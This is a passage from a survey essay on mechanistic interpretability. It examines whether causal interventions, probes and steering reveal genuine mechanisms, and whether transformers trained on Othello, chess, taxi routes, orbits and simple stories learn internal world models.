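This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. The prompt doesn't mention California, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain why the answer changes to California's capital. The swap also worked with some places that aren't American states, though these sometimes needed a stronger intervention. These results are evidence that the representation affects the model's answer, but not that the model encodes causal structure.

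Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Some of the tests also fix activity up to a chosen layer at values that already agree with the graph's direct effects, so agreement in those layers is guaranteed and isn't independent evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

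### States the model never reaches

All these methods assume that the altered hidden state is one the model might have had anyway. Setting a feature to a negative multiple of its value clearly breaks this assumption, but gentler interventions often do too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric reason. Suppose the hidden states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They also measured the effect and found that mean-difference vectors and distributed alignment search both produced states that differed from the natural ones.

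This is often harmless, because later layers ignore many directions. But Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which steering gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural hidden states for each class. Adding the mean-difference vector to the class-B states gives:

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
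|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both steered states now count as A, but the first gets its entire score from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. If we move that state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, its score falls back to zero. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the vector had worked through the network's normal mechanism for recognising A.

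Makelov and colleagues show how a search for a single direction can go wrong in the same way. Consider a hidden state with two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but is zero for both prompts. Neither number explains the model's behaviour. Now patch along the diagonal between them:

state for prompt A = (1, 0), state for prompt B = (−1, 0), v = (1, 1)/√2

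patched B = (−1, 0) + (0.71 − (−0.71)) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch turns the difference in the unused number into a value of 1 in the number that later layers read. The output then changes as if the diagonal had encoded the difference between the prompts.

Makelov and colleagues also found real cases of this problem. In a task called indirect object identification, a model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. After "Anna and Tom picked up a coin. Tom handed it to", the model should continue with "Anna". Distributed alignment search found a direction inside one feedforward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. However, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information that held up under further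 tests, and they argued that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

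This is hard to settle on an ordinary model, because nobody knows in advance which patches work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways after an intervention to check whether it had depended on them.

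In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When distributed alignment search ran on the model with planted pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways, except with one kind that was harder to exploit. The search therefore takes a shortcut when there is an easy one. Checking that the altered state looks natural doesn't rule out such shortcuts, because on this task the successes that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

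In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful ordinary interventions showed signs of depending on abnormal activity in later neurons. This favours Wu and colleagues, but the test caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those in which individual neurons left their normal range. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the most prominent directions in Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 percent of the search's remaining successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious.

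Researchers can reduce the risk by penalising unnatural states during the search. On GPT-2, such a penalty cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. When the search had no access to the genuine directions, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but nearly all of them were still false.

### Too many algorithms fit

Even if every altered state were natural, a match between network and algorithm might mean little. Distributed alignment search uses linear rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must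 keep enough information to identify the input, and each possible output must be reachable from some hidden state in every layer. The network must also be big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

An example from Geiger and colleagues helps explain why. Imagine a network for the pairs puzzle that stores *left* but computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, without ever computing *right*. A map can still produce a variable that behaves like *right* by comparing *left* with the final answer, because *right* is true exactly when the two agree. Suppose we change *left* through this map and hold the supposed *right* fixed. To keep the three consistent, the map has to rewrite the stored final answer. The network then outputs what the algorithm predicts, but only because the map has carried out the algorithm's last step.

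Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They used non-linear maps to align an algorithm for indirect object identification with Pythia models, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on models with random parameters, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, a sufficiently complex map gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000.

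An over-powerful probe can learn the task itself, and Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity as a check for this. Interventions have the same problem, because the map that defines an intervention can also learn the task.

Two further results suggest restricting the test to linear maps. Non-linear maps failed when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. The accuracy of linear maps rose during the model's training roughly in step with its performance, as one would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But the researchers concede that they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps, and that a linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

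Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives perfect control over its output. But they call the required maps gerrymandered and deny that every such match is an explanation. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested cases. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by working out *left* and *right*, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. An alignment that holds only for the inputs used to find it gives no reason to expect correct predictions on new ones.

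This seems the right standard, and it makes the theorem much less damaging for studies that use linear maps and test them on new kinds of input. It still doesn't make the answer unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that several algorithms can fit the same part of a network, and several parts the same algorithm, so alignment is necessary but not sufficient for implementing an algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even an exact match doesn't by itself determine where the network represents each variable.

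Sun and Toneva propose the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. If the hidden states of one model's variants are no closer to that model's than to the other's, the two models probably work alike. On indirect object identification, the average similarity score between the GPT-2 and Pythia families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Earlier work had also found different mechanisms in the two families. The method only works if someone has already identified which components matter.

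### Readable long before it matters

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined how often information that a probe can read also has a causal role. The study tracked both properties through training in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, Xun tested eight copies, saved between step 1,000 and step 143,000, on four families of tasks. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers, with or without distractions such as competing cues in the prompt or a strong prior expectation.

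Each test had three parts. A linear probe tried to read the correct answer from the residual stream. A second measurement checked how well the model's own output scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Finally, Xun steered the model by adding the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state, and measured the change in

s = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

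To judge whether the change was more than noise, Xun compared it with the effect of random directions of the same length:

z = (effect of probe direction − mean effect of random directions) / standard deviation of random effects

The probe scored at least 0.99 (chance is 0.5) at every model size from the first copy onward. The models' own outputs reached high scores much later. For the largest model, the equivalent score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, and passed 0.9 only at the last copy. Steering had almost no effect. Of the 48 combinations of size and training step, 43 had a z between −2 and 2. Four had a z below −2, all within the first 2,000 steps, so pushing towards the correct answer made it less likely. The only z above 2 was 2.49, for the largest model at step 8,000, and this effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

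In most of these tests the representations never became causal, although the paper's subtitle describes them as becoming readable before they become causal. Variation in the hidden states along the probe's direction grew by a factor of up to 57, but steering became no more effective. A smaller replication on OLMo-2, another family of open models, gave weaker evidence of the same pattern.

The study is good evidence that a direction that works for reading may not work for steering, but much weaker evidence that the models ignored the information. A probe's direction is whatever best separates the labels, and later layers may use the same variable along a different direction, which a mean-difference vector or distributed alignment search might have found. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the biggest effect in the study. Chance would put about two of the 48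 results outside the band from −2 to 2, so the single positive result means little. The study also couldn't compare the near-perfect probe scores with those from an untrained network, because the earliest copy already had 1,000 steps of training. That comparison would show how much of the answer was readable from the prompt itself.

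## Do models trained on moves and trajectories learn the system behind them?

It is hard to check whether a language model correctly represents the situation an ordinary paragraph describes, because nobody can write down the complete state of that situation. For games, street grids and orbits, a short program can compute the exact state at every step, and researchers can compare it with the hidden states of a transformer trained only on the moves or trajectories. These transformers are small and are not trained on language, but they have the same architecture and training objective as a language model. Studying them can show whether predicting the next token is ever enough to produce an internal model of whatever generates the tokens.

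*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) was an early test of whether language models trained on chess moves track the board. The move "e2e4" takes a piece from the square e2 to the square e4. If a prompt stops after "e2", researchers can check whether the model's next token is a square that the piece on e2 can move to. The study found that transformers could track a game quite well, but it looked only at their outputs and did not establish how they represented the board internally.

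### Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a model trained on the simpler game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, not the colours of the discs, although the colours determine which moves are legal.

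"Emergent World Representations" describes an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and another trained on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time and the second's 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. A further experiment tested whether the model had just memorised games by removing every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the training data. The retrained model's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

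They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes on the random-games model got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network.

To find out whether the model used this board, they edited it. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6. They changed the hidden state h in small steps until the probe read a black one:

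h ← h − α × (gradient of the probe's error, measured against the edited board)

They repeated this at several layers, because later layers also draw on information that the first edit misses. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This second result is more impressive because the model can't have memorised the legal moves for boards that never occurred in training.

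One worry is that a nonlinear probe might do part of the computation itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it by changing the labels. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. With 1 for black and −1 for white,

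colour = m × t

A linear probe can read whether a piece is "mine" or "yours", or whose turn it is, if each has its own direction in the hidden state. But a piece's color depends on both, and a linear probe can't multiply them, so it will fail to read "black" and "white" from a model that encodes "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached up to 99.6 percent accuracy, while those for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75 percent.

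Adding one vector to the hidden state at every layer could also flip a disc, which left 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02 errors. The directions used to read the board therefore also worked for changing it, which is often not the case in language models.

Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so cruder cues may be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the internal board still worked in this phase, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the model apparently has more than one way to arrive at the same moves.

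The 2024 analysis *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* found that the model's internal computations correspond to many separate heuristics and not to a coherent world model, according to a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues. An invented example of such a heuristic is "if D3 has just been played, D4 is yours and D5 is mine, then D4 becomes mine". Enough of these local rules would give the correct board in most games, although none of them expresses the general rule about trapped lines.

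This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to. The probes and edits show that the model represents the state of the board and uses it, while the heuristics are how it computes that state. A network can represent the board accurately while updating it with many special-case rules, but we should then expect mistakes in unusual positions that no rule covers.

Later work suggests that other networks also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that all of them learned very similar features of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes could read the board from the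 model's activations, and Karvonen used the probes to edit this internal board. The model also estimated how skilled the players were, which helps predict their moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations increased the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

For language models, Othello-GPT is an existence proof that learning to predict tokens can produce a representation of something the tokens don't describe, and that the network can use it. But 20 million random games cover the small world of Othello far more evenly than any collection of text covers the real world. Text is more like championship play because people write it for a purpose, and the board was harder to read from the model trained on championship games, where the best nonlinear probes got 9.4 percent of squares wrong. That model also had far fewer games to learn from, so we can't tell how much of the difference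 comes from the kind of data.

### Two tests of coherence

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model has learned the game behind them. Vafa and colleagues, in their 2024 study of taxi routes, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99 percent of states. Detecting this failure requires testing longer sequences of moves.

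Their two metrics do this for any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

The Manhattan models did badly on the compression metric, which checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. A pair of sequences scores zero if the model accepts even one continuation after one sequence but rejects it after the other.

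The distinction metric takes sequences that lead to different states. Suppose a taxi can go north from both of two corners, but can then turn east only if it started from the first. "North" doesn't distinguish the corners, but "north, east" does. The metric has two parts:

recall = share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts in the first state and rejects in the second

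precision = share of the continuations that distinguish the states for the model and also do so in reality

The model that ignores its columns has a recall of zero. Vafa and colleagues trained their taxi models on shortest paths, shortest paths with each street's length varied randomly to imitate traffic, and random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
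|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They asked the model for routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, then ran an algorithm that used Manhattan's real streets where the routes allowed and added new ones only when necessary. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. A few random errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one.

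The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours on the models by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The share of valid journeys from the shortest-paths model fell from 99 to 66 percent when 1 percent of turns were replaced, and to 6 percent when 10 percent were replaced. The random-walk model was far more robust, completing 51 percent of journeys even when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

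The same contrast appeared in Othello. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored well on both metrics and handled detours, while the one trained on championship games scored badly on them and failed as soon as a detour occurred.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the metrics to language models, using puzzles about where three people sit. Two different lists of clues can leave the same seating arrangements possible, and a model should accept the same further clues after either list. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but scored only 0.21 on the compression metric, which tests this. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores can't be used to judge current models. GPT-4's results still show that a model can answer every question of one kind correctly while treating equivalent descriptions differently.

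### Inside the taxi model

When a map reconstructed from a model's routes is inaccurate, the model may have learned an inaccurate map, or it may have learned an accurate one but failed to track its position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model to find out which.

They first ran the test that the original probe left undone, which is to alter the encoded intersection. For every intersection X they computed a direction u(X), the average hidden state at X minus the average over all intersections. They then chose pairs, X and T, that were each one move away from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they changed the hidden state after layer 11:

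ĥ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

In 93 percent of 200 such cases, the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It chose that move in 8 percent of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit. The encoded position therefore causally affects which move the model chooses.

The model also encodes which intersections the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the model's internal direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6 percent of the streets they tested. They also found a separate representation of which way the destination lies. When they ablated it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached a distant destination.

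Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's bad routes, despite its good map, to the way it stores the map. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the closest other direction (cosine 0.67), so a signal of strength 1 for the true intersection also registers as about 0.67 for another. This does no harm while the true signal is strong, but if it weakens and noise grows, the wrong intersection can register more strongly, and the model may propose a turn that doesn't exist at the true one.

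The tests by Vafa and colleagues created these conditions. Training journeys started 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. The signal for the current position became much weaker when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had 20 or more to go, which almost never happened in training. Forced detours created the same situation.

The compression metric measures something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could decode the correct shared intersection from both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the metric. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the two taxis at different intersections.

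Finally, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success under detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The last two remained far from perfect, so either the intervention was crude or failing to track its location isn't the model's only problem.

This changes the original conclusion only for the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its hidden states, but only 12.7 percent from those of the shortest-paths model and 17.1 percent from those of the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues' probes gave the right position over 90 percent of the time for all three models, but that figure is an average over journeys, so it isn't directly comparable. It can be high even if a probe often fails at intersections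 that taxis seldom visit. The random-walk model was also trained on the most data, 91 million routes compared with 31 million and 2.9 million for the other two, so the randomness of its routes may not be the only reason its map is better.

The distinction between having a bad map and using a good one badly also matters for language models. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, drew on the taxi study, which two of them had worked on, to argue that the evidence for world models in language models is "at best mixed". They warned economists not to treat a language model's errors as noise around an accurate world model. In the random-walk model, however, many of the errors are noise around an accurate map. The warning still holds in practice, because wrong answers harm users whatever their cause, but wrong answers alone can't show that a language model lacks the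 structure needed to answer correctly.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Another way to test coherence is to search for sequences on which a model fails. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. Chess has too many sequences to check them all, but a single counterexample shows that a model isn't sound.

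Their strongest adversary plays white against the model. For each of its own legal moves, it looks at the probabilities the model would then give to illegal replies, and it picks the move with the highest score:

score(move) = highest probability of any illegal reply after that move

They trained 24 models on six sets of games, some random and some played by people or chess engines, and none was sound. Those trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a model trained on ten million random games, and even an opponent that moved at random got one in 67 percent. Small errors adding up over a game account for only a small part of these rates. At 99.9 percent accuracy, only about 7 percent of games in which a model makes 75 moves would contain an illegal one.

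The model trained on 16 million human games from the site Lichess was much harder to attack than those trained on random games when play started from openings in its training data. About 39 percent of attacks succeeded. When each side first made 30 random moves, the figure rose to 86 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play gives high probability to only a few sensible moves, which keeps its games in positions like those in its training data.

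They also argue that the boards that probes decode from these models play little part in how the models choose moves. If a model picks its moves from the encoded board, an adversary that makes that board as wrong as possible should cause many illegal moves, but this adversary was weak. When it did force an illegal move from a model trained on one of the largest datasets, that move was legal on the decoded board in only 2 to 19 percent of cases, so the probe usually had the relevant part of the board right even when the model made an illegal move.

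This seems to contradict Karvonen, who edited the board inside a chess model. One possible explanation is that Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where most of the computation for choosing a move is already done and the model may no longer need the board. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began halfway through the network or earlier, and those to the taxi model came after layer 11 of 48. Balogh and Jelasity's result is good evidence that a board can be decodable at a layer where the model doesn't use it, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it at any layer.

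A language model's average accuracy on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case. The test is hard to apply to language models because it needs a complete set of rules for deciding which continuations are illegal. It would work for programming languages and formal proofs, which have such rules, but not for stories.

### Adapting to a new task

Vafa and colleagues (2025) test whether a learned structure carries over to new tasks, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many patterns fit the few examples it has seen. The method trains the whole model a little further and examines its new predictions, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's hidden states.

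For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels that it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different random labellings.

There is no correct answer for a board that didn't occur among the 100 examples. But two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. This gives two scores:

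respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

Randomly assigned labels differ between two boards only half the time, so the scores are rescaled to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello didn't help.

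The boards that the model confused tended to have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that the model had learned which moves are possible but not the board itself. In the taxi model, the directions for intersections with the same legal moves also lie close together, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all intersections apart. This suggests a less pessimistic reading, in which a hundred examples may be enough to pick up the coarse grouping but too few to pick up the finer differences.

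Other results in the same study support this reading. Vafa and colleagues trained the models on ordinary questions about the board. On whether black or white had more discs, the transformer that had first learned Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the one that started from scratch. On whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 percent. Something useful carried over from the Othello training, although the random-label test failed to detect it.

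### From orbits to forces

The same study contains the orbit experiment, in which a transformer predicted planets' positions accurately but, after further training, got the forces on them wrong. Vafa and colleagues had trained it on ten million simulated sequences, and its R² for positions was above 0.9999. For the force between planet and sun, Newton's law gives

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find out which law the model's force predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches through formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Two examples are

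F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The paper concludes that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

The evidence that the model failed to predict forces is strong. The resulting law was still wrong when Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass. They did this because a light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the model may have had no way to infer that mass in the original experiment. The evidence for a separate law in each sample is weaker. A formula search always returns a formula, and when the predictions are poor, small differences between samples can lead to very different formulas. The successful control shows that the search works on good predictions,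 but it doesn't show that the results are meaningful when the predictions are poor.

They also tried three commercial reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law appears many times in language models' training data, so this tested whether the models would recognise where it applied. The test was much smaller than the main experiment, with only five solar systems and no further training.

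Liu and colleagues replied at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They attribute the failure to how the transformer received its data and name three things it lacked.

The first is smoothness. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Neighbouring bins represent almost the same position, but their tokens start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from data that they are close. Liu and colleagues had the model predict the coordinates as continuous numbers instead.

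A small error in one predicted position becomes part of the input for the next, and ordinary training doesn't teach the model to correct it. Liu and colleagues therefore added noise to the earlier positions during training. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked worse than bins, perhaps because the model was trained without this noise.

With both changes, the transformer learned a sensible model of orbits, but it was Kepler's and not Newton's. It worked out the parameters of the planet's ellipse. Only when Liu and colleagues also restricted the model to recent positions did it represent gravitational forces. A standard approximation helps to explain why:

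next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network with a long record of the orbit can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse. If it has only the last few positions, it can't fit an ellipse reliably, so it needs the acceleration, which depends on the sun's pull.

The reply shows how much the outcome can depend on choices made before training. Liu and colleagues fairly describe their changes as general assumptions that contain little physics, but they knew which law they hoped to find and could keep adjusting until it appeared.

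Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force can predict the same orbit, but only Newton's force explains why the planet's path bends. Training models to predict accurately didn't favour the causal description until the researchers removed the information that made the geometric one easy. Language models train on discrete tokens and can draw on long stretches of earlier text. If a description that leaves out the causes predicts the text equally well, nothing in these experiments suggests that ordinary training would lead a model to learn the causal one instead.

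## Do language models represent abstract relations and intermediate steps?

Othello and taxi routes have exact rules, which most text lacks. But some stories are so simple that a program can work out the situation after every sentence, and researchers have used these stories to test models trained on ordinary text.

### Keeping track of who has what

The language models BART and T5 each have an encoder that reads a whole passage and a decoder that then writes a continuation. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) searched the encoders' hidden states for information about the condition of each object in a story.

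One set of passages listed the contents of several beakers, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from computer-generated text adventures, in which a player might pick up a key or close a chest. The researchers trained the models further on these passages, froze their parameters, and fitted linear probes to predict facts about each object from the hidden states at the words that name it. For a beaker, the probe predicted the final contents from only the hidden states at the words that gave its starting contents. This is possible because an encoder's hidden states at early words can include information from later ones.

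| Method | Beakers correct (%) | All beakers in a passage correct (%) | Game objects correct (%) | Whole game state correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the commonest final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probe beats the assumption that nothing changed by only 13 points per beaker, because many beakers keep their contents. Its advantage is clearer for whole passages, although it got only one in seven of them entirely right. A probe on the original T5, without the extra training, still got 74.1 percent of single beakers right, so most of the information about them was available without that training. Fixed word associations can't explain these results, even though they contain a rough map of the world, because a beaker's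 contents depend on what happens to it in that particular story.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models used this information by combining hidden states from two passages. Both passages began with the same beakers, but one ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. The researchers copied the hidden states at the second beaker's description from the second run into the first, so that both beakers should count as empty, though neither passage had emptied both. Of the instructions that T5 then wrote, 75 percent were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38 and 29 percent in the two original runs. The hidden states at a beaker's description therefore encode its current contents, and the decoder uses this information.

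A more elaborate decoder can do part of the inference itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that a decoder with built-in rules, such as that a carried object moves with its carrier, can combine evidence from several sentences.

### Binding properties to the right things

A model that tracks several people or objects also has to represent which properties belong to which one. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. If a hidden state were just the sum of the word vectors for "cats chase dogs", it would be the same for "dogs chase cats".

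Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models from the Pythia and LLaMA families solve it by adding matching tags. Take the text "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." In simplified form, the hidden states are

Alice + e₁, France + a₁, Bob + e₂, Thailand + a₂

The tags e₁ and a₁ belong together, as do e₂ and a₂. When a question mentions Alice, the model answers with the country whose tag matches hers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to exchange the tags on the two people:

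(Alice + e₁) + (e₂ − e₁) = Alice + e₂

(Bob + e₂) + (e₁ − e₂) = Bob + e₁

The model now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. When the researchers also swapped the tags on the countries, the original answers returned. If the interventions had merely damaged the hidden states, the second swap would have made the answers worse instead of correcting them.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a more general scheme, in which the hidden state combines each item with its role. To combine them, one multiplies every entry of the item's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers, and then adds up the tables. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sentences become:

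| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Adding up the word vectors alone would give (1, 1) for both. In general, the proposal is

hidden state ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for an item, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b convert the summed table into a vector in the model's own coordinates.

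McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the hidden states of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar. They then replaced the model's hidden states with the formula's output, at every layer and for every part of the input that varied between prompts. With suitable roles, average accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. They supplied the roles from their own analysis of each input, so the formula describes how GPT-OSS stores structure but not how it computes it.

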